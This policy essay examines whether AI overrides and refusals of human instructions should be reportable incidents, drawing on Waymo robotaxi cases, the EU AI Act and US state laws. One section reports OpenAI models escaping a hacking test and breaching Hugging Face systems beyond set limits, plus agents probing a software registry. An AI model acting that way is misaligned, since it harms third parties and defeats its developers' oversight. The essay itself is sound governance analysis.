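# Reporting incidents in which AI systems override or refuse human instructions in safety-critical settings

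## What it means for an AI system to override or refuse an instruction

AI systems now drive taxis, move goods through warehouses, assist in hospitals and help run infrastructure, and they do not always follow the instructions people give them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had incident reporting, in which companies and staff report accidents and close calls to a body that collects the reports. The practice is new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what counts as a reportable incident under the European, Californian and New York laws. None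 of the three requires a report solely because a system went against a human instruction. People disagree about whether they should, especially for systems that can injure people or cut off an essential service.

On May 8, 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, approached. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account, drawing on the recall notice that Waymo later filed. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, drawing on the same notice, adds that the car had first come to a complete halt at the stop line. Waymo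 filed the notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on November 19, more than six months after the crash and 13 days after the company had finished updating the software, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Did the car disobey the officer, or did it only lose sight of him? The answer depends on what the words mean.

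### The terms

An *instruction* is a command, standing rule or stop signal that an authorized person gives an AI system. Examples include an officer's raised hand and a press of the emergency stop button on a factory robot, but not a passer-by's shout. An AI system *overrides* an instruction when it acts contrary to a person's current command. It *refuses* an instruction when it declines to carry it out and instead does nothing or something safer. Both are *non-compliance events*, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone is harmed. Engineers also use "override" when a human driver takes control from the software, but it is best to call that a *takeover* because the person is acting rather than the AI system.

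Under these definitions, the May 8 crash followed an override, because the officer had told the car to stay and it moved though nobody had released it. The blocked view explains the event, but it still counts as an override.

A *safety-critical deployment* is a use in which a wrong action can kill or injure someone or disrupt an essential service. The *provider* builds the AI system or places it on the market, and the *operator* (the "deployer" in the EU's AI Act) runs it in the field. Waymo is both, since it builds the driving software and owns the cars. For a hospital robot, the provider and operator are usually different organizations. The manufacturer may hold the technical records while only the hospital's staff saw what happened, so lawmakers have to decide which of them must report an incident.

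All of this assumes that something outside the system can change what the system does. Engineers call that property controllability, and an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers it. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the specification requires that control be practically possible and that the controller be external to the system, but not that the controller be human. A separate program that cuts the power would therefore qualify. The paper explains that the specification doesn't require a human because people can neither observe nor interpret the critical changes inside most AI systems fast enough to step in.

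The definition of an instruction is narrower because it requires a person, but the person's command can reach the machine through other software, as many now do. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that under California rules that took effect in July 2026, local officials can order a company to clear its driverless cars out of an emergency area within two minutes. The company's systems then pass the order to the cars, and a car that stays where it is has still gone against a person's instruction. An automatic command with no human decision behind it would fall outside the definition, though a failure to obey it might be just as dangerous.

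### Four causes that look alike from outside

Someone standing on the pavement sees a car drive past an officer and can tell very little about why.

An AI system may override or refuse an instruction because its provider intended it to. For example, a robot arm that works beside people makes a protective stop when its sensors detect a person too close, and it stays halted even though its program calls for the next movement. Similarly, a car may decline to hand the steering to its driver in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. When the provider has intended and documented such behaviour, it is a *designed refusal*, not a fault. If the design is bad, the machine is still working as specified, and the specification needs to be corrected.

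The system may also have failed to perceive or understand the instruction. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 near San Francisco to clear debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and everyone is supposed to stay behind them, though no sign or signal states this. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being "plenty confused" on first meeting one as a human driver, but slowing down anyway. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, a Waymo car tried to get past until several officers blocked it with their vehicles, after which it stayed back. The software most likely did not treat a weaving patrol car as an order, but the cause is not public, and the Highway Patrol told reporters that it had not been in touch with Waymo about the event.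 The May 8 crash was similar, except that the car registered the signal, which then lost its effect once the officer was out of view. Such failures are faults because someone with the authority to do so gave a lawful order in a customary form, and a competent driver would have followed it.

A malfunction can also make a machine act against a command that it received intact. The best-known physical example is an undisputed fault that involved no AI. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading and pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it up.

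The last possibility, which attracts the most attention, is that the system registers the instruction and pursues its task anyway. Waymo described a clear case in a December 2025 recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Drivers in the United States must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, so they had evidently registered the signal, but some then drove on too early. The software includes features that keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and, in Waymo's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

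"Registers" is not meant to imply defiance. The software processed the stop signal, but another goal outweighed it. Nothing had broken in the ordinary sense, and the feature that moved the cars had a sensible purpose. Waymo still treated the behaviour as a defect and recalled 3,067 vehicles. This seems right, because a provider that documents a rule and then ships software that gives something else priority has made an error, even if every component runs as written. The remedy reversed the ranking, but it is unclear how well that worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into further school-bus violations. The Straits Times reported that most of them occurred after Waymo had said the remedy was in place.

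Providers sometimes do not tell these causes apart. In July 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two explanations joined by "and/or". The software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, and/or it failed to recognise the zone. The first is a competing goal and the second a failure of perception. Waymo owns every car involved and still left the question open, so if a rule required reports for only one of these causes, whether an incident was reported would depend heavily on the reporter's guess.

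Sources can disagree about whether a system overrode an instruction at all. On November 20, 2026, a Waymo car entered a police scene in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that it drove through the tape. In the same report, Waymo says an officer had tied the tape to a patrol car, and that the tape came loose and fell in front of the stationary taxi, which inched forward and then stopped when an officer signalled. By Waymo's account, the car obeyed the only live command it was given.

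### Three hard cases

When two people give an AI system conflicting orders, it has to act against one of them, so on a strict reading every such conflict produces a non-compliance event. For example, an officer may signal a driverless car to stop while the operator's remote support worker tells it to clear the junction. To be useful, the definition needs a ranking of whose orders take priority. Traffic law generally puts the officer first, and a provider can write that into the design. If the car then stays put, that is a designed refusal of the support worker's order. Where no ranking exists, such as when two doctors of equal standing give a hospital robot conflicting orders, the event is as much evidence of a gap in the hospital's procedures as of a problem with the robot.

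It can also be unclear whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to give it. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. If that person has no authority to direct traffic, the wave is not an instruction, and a car that ignores it has not refused one. But road workers sometimes do have that authority, and a high-visibility vest may not be enough for the car, or someone reading its logs later, to tell whether the wearer has it.

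A refusal that prevents an accident is still a non-compliance event, because the definition depends on the command and the response, not the outcome. Suppose a worker orders a robot arm to continue while a colleague's hand is in the way, and the arm stays still. That counts as non-compliance. If the definition excused every refusal that turned out well, it would also excuse lucky failures. For example, a self-driving taxi might fail to recognise an officer's wave to proceed and so stand still while a lorry runs through the junction. The failure saves the passenger by luck, but on another day it could leave the car blocking an ambulance. It is better to count both events and record that the maker designed the arm's refusal but not the taxi's. Whether anyone should have to report the arm's refusal is a separate question, and a protective stop that occurs many times a shift is poorly suited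 to a reporting form.

Finally, a standing rule may conflict with a live command, as when an officer waves a car through a red light. An override is defined against a person's *current* command, so a car that waits at the light has refused an instruction, while a car that follows the officer has overridden nothing. Deciding which instruction the car should follow is harder. Hogan also gives the example of a police detour that leads a robotaxi onto a highway where it may not drive. This could now happen in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. If an officer directs one of these cars up a freeway ramp, the officer's command conflicts with the department's rule. A car that stays off the ramp refuses the officer by design, and its maker seems to have had no other option.

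### How a reporting duty is built

A law that requires incident reporting must specify who reports, what triggers the duty, the deadline, the recipient, any protection for the reporter, and what the recipient does next. People who agree that incidents should be reported often disagree about nearly all of these details. Wei and Heim, who compared nine American industries from dams to pesticides, put the purpose of reporting ahead of them all. A system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same failure, or at accountability, so that somebody answers for it. Wei and Heim found few systems that achieve both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. For example, few people will voluntarily report their own failures directly to an agency that can fine them.

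The EU's AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to report incidents. Aviation collects reports from a wider range of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians, because different people see different things. In one study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, cited by Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that came from other sources.

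A *reporting trigger* is a condition that obliges someone to file a report. A *harm threshold* is a trigger that only serious harm meets or, in some laws, imminent harm. Sidhu and colleagues class the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" as mainly a harm threshold. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. An *event trigger* depends on what the system did, whether or not harm followed. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, uses both types. Loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls is reportable even without injury, if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially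 increases catastrophic risk.

Much of the disagreement is about the *near miss*, an event that caused no serious harm but could have. In the school-bus events, for example, police issued 12 citations but no car hit anyone, so a harm threshold like the European one would probably have required no report. A rule triggered by the event itself could have applied from September 22, 2025, when Waymo's monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first case, 79 days before the recall notice reached NHTSA. Near misses and refusals overlap, but many near misses involve no instruction, and many refusals, including the robot arm's, endanger nobody.

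The AI Act allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other reportable incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A short deadline requires everyone to know what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the open problems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. It is unclear whether these call for eleven reports or one report about a single flaw.

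AI Act reports mostly go to national market surveillance authorities, and SB 53 reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Reports could also go to the sector's regulator. California's motor vehicle department, for instance, must already be told within 72 hours when an officer issues a notice of noncompliance to a driverless-car company. Another option is a body with no power to punish.

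*Protected reporting* means reporting under rules that limit how a report can be used to punish or sue the person or company that made it. Confidentiality is a weaker protection, because an agency can keep the name of that person or company from the public and still fine them.

The recipient of an incident report may share the information within the industry, publish it, audit the company or impose restrictions. California's freeway ban was one such restriction. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its closed-lane events.

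### Three positions and five questions

Some people think companies should be required to report only when their system has caused serious harm or is about to. Others think the override or refusal should itself be reportable, because a machine that does not respond to human commands is dangerous even before it hurts anyone. A third group opposes any new reporting requirement and would rely on voluntary reporting and the regulators who already oversee roads, hospitals, aircraft and power stations.

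These are partly differences of temperament about regulation, but they also rest on factual claims that the record of older industries can test. Five questions divide the three camps:

- Do harmless overrides give warning of later accidents?
- Can a law define a trigger that yields useful reports and not a flood of protective stops?
- Will operators notice the events, and report them truthfully?
- What do regulators see at present, and what do they do with it?
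- What does reporting cost, and who pays?

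## The view that only harmful events should be reportable

On this view, companies should have to report an incident only when serious harm has occurred or is imminent. If a robot ignores a stop command and hits nobody, the manufacturer should fix the fault but doesn't need to tell a regulator.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took a similar position after the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed a national database of AI incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warned that a sweeping requirement would burden developers and operators and might not produce much useful information. He preferred "a more focused approach on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities". That wording could cover a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone,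 so Thierer may not want to limit reporting strictly to harmful events.

Thierer was criticising a proposal by Caroline Jeanmarie, the Future Society's director of US AI governance. She would make reports compulsory only for grave events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses would be voluntary. She and Thierer seem to disagree more about the database than about which reports should be compulsory.

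### Why wait for harm?

Harm is easier to verify than an override or refusal. A death or a broken hip leaves medical records, which a regulator can check without the company's help. The evidence of an override is mostly in logs that the company holds, and accounts of the same event can conflict, as they did over the police tape in Phoenix. But a regulator who confirms that a patient died still needs the logs to work out whether the AI system contributed to the death.

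A harm threshold also keeps the number of reports down. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defends the focus on serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities could receive a flow of reports that call for no action. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the national authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. An authority could do that for a few dozen injuries a year, but not for protective stops, which a single warehouse might log by the hundred. This is a good argument against making every non-compliance event reportable. It does not show that the threshold should be injury, because an event can be more serious than a protective stop without injuring anyone.

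Another argument for this view is legal certainty, since a company that can be fined for not reporting an incident should be able to tell when it has to report one. It is usually clear whether somebody died, but often unclear whether a car disobeyed an instruction. Waymo itself could not say whether its cars had failed to recognise construction zones or had given priority to something else. However, few laws cover only deaths, and words like "serious" and "irreversible" remove some of the certainty.

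Finally, a report can become evidence in court. Thierer worried that a database would invite litigation, and a manufacturer would understandably not want to give plaintiffs a dated admission that its robot ignored a stop button. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, tells Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they expect a report to bring punishment or a shutdown. Laseter wants as much disclosure as possible, but his point still counts against a broad reporting duty with penalties attached. Jeanmarie thinks the litigation worry is backwards, because a company that reported incidents, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements has documented its own diligence. That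 seems right for a company that fixed the fault, but a report would not help a company that filed it and did nothing else. Neither she nor Thierer cites cases that would show which kind of company is more common.

All four arguments depend on the rarely stated premise that little is lost by waiting until a fault causes harm. That holds if harmless overrides give no useful warning of later accidents. If they do, a regulator who first hears of a fault when it injures someone has missed a chance to prevent the injury.

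### What counts as serious under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms on a short list. Which incidents qualify depends heavily on the adjectives in that list, and the Commission's draft is mostly an attempt to define them.

Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include a power substation that nobody can repair or replace for years and patient records that nobody can restore. If an AI system blacked out a city for a day, the blackout alone would probably not qualify,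 although any resulting deaths would. The infringement of fundamental-rights obligations is also on the list, but the Commission interprets this as covering only significant and large-scale interference.

The Commission describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, with "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. Most overrides would therefore be malfunctions, but a refusal the system was designed to make would not. Even a malfunction must be reported only if it causes one of the listed harms.

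The proposed causation test is what lawyers call a "but for" test. The malfunction is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count, so if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the reading and gives the wrong treatment, the system has caused the harm even though the doctor made the final decision. The Commission would exclude harm that results from wrong, unexpected use or unexpected errors by the people using the system.

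That exclusion could matter a lot for overrides. Suppose a porter shouts "stop" at a robot that responds only to a button, and the robot breaks his foot. The manufacturer may say the porter made an error, and he may reply that anyone would shout. The porter probably has the better argument, because the Act covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but the manufacturer decides whether to file the report.

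### The clocks and the operator's part

The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must normally report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects such a link. If the facts are still unclear, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The Commission recommends this for infrastructure failures, because two days may be too short to learn whether the damage is irreversible.

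Under the text of the Act, the outer time limit for reporting runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A manufacturer could therefore lose part of that time if a hospital is slow to tell it about the incident.

Article 26(5) is meant to prevent this. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission would read "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties would pass to the operator, so a hospital could have to investigate software it did not write. A less noticed part of the article does not depend on harm. An operator with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used according to its instructions, must tell the provider or distributor and the authority,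 and suspend its use.

The Act also requires providers to investigate. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission counts software updates among such alterations. The rule suits software well because a company that can update a whole fleet overnight could otherwise remove the evidence along with the fault.

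The Commission's interpretations are not final. Article 73 required it to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. It published a draft on September 26 and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). No final version appears to have followed. Several lists in the draft still end with an ellipsis in square brackets. The 24-hour and 5% figures are proposals, and a company could not yet rely on either.

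### Most of the dangerous machines are elsewhere

If a driverless taxi in Hamburg ignored an officer's signal, the incident would not be reportable under Article 73 even if the taxi killed a pedestrian. The Act leaves AI systems in motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment to the laws on those products, and the Commission's draft confirms that Article 73 does not cover them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists rail systems in the same group.

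Medical devices are a partial exception. They fall under the Act, but Article 73 requires their providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI-guided surgical robot injures a patient, device law governs the report.

The Commission would treat AI that manages road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity in the same way, because those sectors already have two reporting laws. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires notice within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts, or could significantly disrupt, an essential service. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72, and a final report about a month later. NIS2 also covers incidents that are only "capable of causing" severe operational disruption.

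The exception in Article 73 is probably narrower than the Commission suggests, because it applies to *providers* that are subject to equivalent reporting duties. A power company is clearly subject to the two directives, but the firm that sold it load-balancing software may not be. Read literally, the Act would still require that firm to report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days. The Commission's draft also explains when a provider should treat a disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident, which would make little sense if only rights violations had to be reported. The final guidance will have to settle this.

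If the Commission's broader reading holds, the carve-outs mean that the AI Act's harm threshold, the best known in AI law, would hardly apply to injuries from cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices, or to failures of the power and water supply. Sector laws cover those settings, and at least the two infrastructure directives have a lower threshold than the Act. Article 73 alone therefore doesn't show that Europe requires reports only after harm.

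It is less clear which reporting rules apply to industrial machinery. The Commission's draft puts it under Article 73, and a second report under machinery law may also be required. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also amends the Machinery Regulation, so the draft may be out of date on this point.

### What Article 73 covers today

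Article 73 probably does not require any incidents to be reported yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Omnibus does not change the start dates of duties it does not specifically address. Article 73 may well be formally in force, then, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the Omnibus postponed Article 6, the provision that makes a system high-risk.

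According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. On the most natural reading, no provider owes an Article 73 report before then.

Mondaq adds that operators of high-risk systems already in service before these dates come under the Act only if the design later changes significantly. A hospital that buys a robot in July 2028 and never has it redesigned could run it for a decade with no report due under Article 73. Public authorities may be in a different position, because it is unclear whether the Omnibus delays the rules for them.

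### The separate rule for general-purpose models

The delay does not affect the Act's other reporting duty. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

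The Act does not specify how long that is, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines, which closely follow Article 73 with one important addition.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
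|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. Updates follow every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The final report must add an analysis of the root cause and any patterns connected to the incident found in the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

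Near misses also appear elsewhere in the Code, where they can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a compliance-training firm. The Code therefore sets a higher threshold for reporting an event to the AI Office than for requiring the company to examine it. Someone who favours harm thresholds could reasonably like this arrangement, since the company has to learn from harmless events but the regulator does not have to read about them until something serious follows.

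The Code also addresses the fear of lawsuits. Its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this does not stop a court from reading the report. act legal compares the principle to data breach notification under European privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether it will hold in practice.

### The American thresholds

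The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. It does have duties for particular products and, more recently, state laws for the most advanced models.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, amended in 2025, requires companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. A crash is a lower bar than an injury, since a car can hit something without hurting anyone, but it is still a consequence. The order is meant to capture collisions like the one on May 8, but not the school-bus violations, because the cars hit nothing.

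*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes three state laws on AI models that share essentially one definition of a reportable event. California's SB 53 calls it a "critical safety incident" and usually gives developers 15 days to report it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the limit to 72 hours. A developer that works in all three states will presumably plan around the 72-hour limit.

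Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident requires injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is the part on models that deceive their own developer, which does not require anyone to be hurt.

This part comes closer than anything else in the three laws to treating a system's behavior itself as reportable. It still would not cover most overrides, because a model that openly ignores a command to stop has not deceived anyone.

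### A hospital robot that does not stop

Suppose a nurse presses the stop button on a robot carrying medicines along a hospital corridor, and the robot drives on for ten metres before halting. Nobody is in the way, so nobody is hurt. If only harmful events were reportable, no one would have to report this.

In the EU, the robot may not be high-risk even after August 2028. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* sets out two conditions for AI in products. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess it before sale. Even if the robot meets both conditions and machinery still falls under Article 73, the manufacturer does not have to report the failed stop, because it is a malfunction that led to none of the listed harms. The hospital might have to report it under the risk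 provision in Article 26(5) if it concludes that the robot is unsafe in normal use. One unexplained failure may not persuade the hospital of that, particularly as it would then have to take the robot out of service.

If the robot assists in surgery instead, it is a medical device. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of high-risk AI, but under the medical-device exemption, any physical harm is reported under device law. The Medical Device Regulation counts any malfunction of a device as an incident. According to the Commission's draft, sector laws generally define incidents by their actual or potential consequences, so an incident involving the surgical robot is more likely to be reportable than one involving the robot in the corridor.

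Article 55 would apply only if a general-purpose model controlled the robot, and then only to the provider of that model. Because the event caused no serious harm, the provider would at most record it as a near miss. The three American state laws apply to developers of frontier models, and the robot's maker probably isn't one. The event also involved no injury or deception. NHTSA's order covers road vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee an American surgical robot, and it has its own system for device failures.

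If the nurse had been standing two metres further along the corridor, the same fault would have caused the robot to break her hip. Article 73 would then have required the manufacturer to report the incident within 15 days, investigate it, and not update the software before reporting.

A defender of harm thresholds can accept this but reply that manufacturers have good reason to fix a broken stop button without a regulator's help, and that the law has to set some threshold for reporting. This reply is reasonable for a single hospital with a conscientious supplier. It is weaker if forty hospitals each see the failure once and treat it as a glitch, because then only the manufacturer can notice the pattern, and only if the hospitals tell it about the failures.

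### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models went far beyond the limits OpenAI had set. Nobody was injured. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*.

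OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which later demanded more information. It is unclear whether the company had to report it. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the breach, since it caused none of the listed harms. They note that the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents involving these models, but the guidelines are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to this article in support of their doubts, which suggests that the Act's text is hard to apply.

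The Code of Practice is more helpful, because its five-day category includes serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. It says it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and it made a public statement five days later. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, the company had informed them before that statement. If that briefing counts as an initial report, OpenAI seems to have met the deadline.

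A separate objection, unrelated to harm, is that the breach happened during a test. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, say that the Act does not apply to testing because it exempts research. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, explains that the exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act can still apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. This position makes sense as policy, because it would be strange to exempt a test because it was meant to stay in the laboratory when it did not. It is less clear whether the wording of the Act supports the official's position, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

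Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed nothing about two other events. In one, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. In the other, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Hennis had reported earlier that OpenAI did file a report about the website, but Euractiv's later account contradicts this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event has to be.

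This case weakens the claim that harm thresholds make it clear when companies must report, because specialists could not agree on whether a large company with good lawyers had to report one of the year's most widely discussed AI incidents. The problem may be this particular threshold, however. The Code names a type of event, a serious cybersecurity breach, and under that heading the answer is fairly easy. The difficulty comes from applying a general list of harms, which the Act defines for AI *systems*, to what a general-purpose model does.

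The result under California's law is less disputed. SB 53's provision on loss of control does not apply because the breach injured no one. The provision on deception is more arguable. The test measured hacking ability and does not seem to have been designed to make the models evade OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests may not help the company. But breaking out of a restricted environment is not obviously deception, and someone would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably raise the same doubt, with a shorter reporting deadline.

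Other laws place reporting duties on the victim of such a breach. Mondaq notes that an organisation whose data an AI agent exposes has the same notification duties as after any other attack. Public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Investors or customers might learn of the break-in this way, but neither rule requires anyone to report that a model went outside its developer's limits.

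### Lowering the threshold

Supporters of harm thresholds can reasonably reply to cases like these that a threshold in the wrong place can be moved. Lawmakers could drop "irreversible" from the AI Act's infrastructure test, so that a serious blackout would count even if power was restored. They could also use NIS2's wording in the Act, to cover events capable of causing severe harm. They could replace SB 53's injury requirement with a list of specific dangerous events, as the Code has done with cybersecurity breaches. None of these changes would require a report each time a robot arm stops to avoid someone's hand.

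The infrastructure directives show that legislators are willing to write such rules. They also suggest that a rule with a harm threshold can require reports before harm occurs. Jeanmarie's split between compulsory reports for grave events and voluntary reports for near misses is another way to cover more incidents.

But lowering the threshold sacrifices some of the clarity that made it attractive. It is harder to establish that a robot could have injured someone than that it did, because the answer depends on the robot's speed and weight, who uses the corridor, and how much bad luck one assumes. The hospital and the manufacturer might honestly disagree, and the manufacturer has an incentive to play down the risk.

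Some cases would still be easy to classify. A rule covering events that could kill someone would surely have applied to Waymo's school-bus violations, because children cross the road in front of stopped buses. No one would have had to decide whether the cars had disobeyed an instruction.

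## The view that the override or refusal should itself be reportable

A hospital robot that keeps rolling for ten metres after a nurse presses its stop button has the same fault whether or not anyone is in the corridor. Supporters of an event trigger think the regulator should hear about that fault, and that if the law requires a report only after an injury, whether the regulator learns of it depends on chance.

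### Why a harmless override might matter

Engineers usually protect people from a dangerous machine in several ways at once. A hospital robot might have sensors that detect people, a speed limit, and a stop button in case the sensors miss someone. Injuries generally happen only when more than one of these fails. But a single failure still leaves the hospital with less protection than its staff believe it has, and if the stop button failed, nurses may go on relying on it.

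Suppose that one failed stop in a hundred injures someone. Unless the manufacturer fixes the fault first, a regulator using a harm threshold will learn of it at the hundredth failure on average, while one using an event trigger will learn of it at the first. Waiting for harm therefore means that about one accident happens before the regulator learns of the fault, however rare accidents are. With a delivery robot, that accident may be a broken hip, which a society might accept in exchange for less paperwork, but with software that balances the load on an electricity grid, it could be a regional blackout. The argument for reporting overrides is much stronger where the first accident could be very large.

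The argument is also stronger for software than for most machinery. A software fault found in one car is probably present in every car running the same release, which is why Waymo's school-bus recall covered thousands of cars, whereas a frayed cable in one lift is little evidence about the lift next door. Wei and Heim give a reason to expect such software faults to reach the public. They draw on normal accident theory, which implies that severe failures in complex systems are inevitable over time, and add that checks before release may not prevent all of them.

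All of this assumes that harmless overrides and accidents have the same causes. Sometimes they do, as on the last flight before the first 737 MAX crash, when the crew encountered the same flight-control fault and landed safely. But one case doesn't show that the causes are usually the same.

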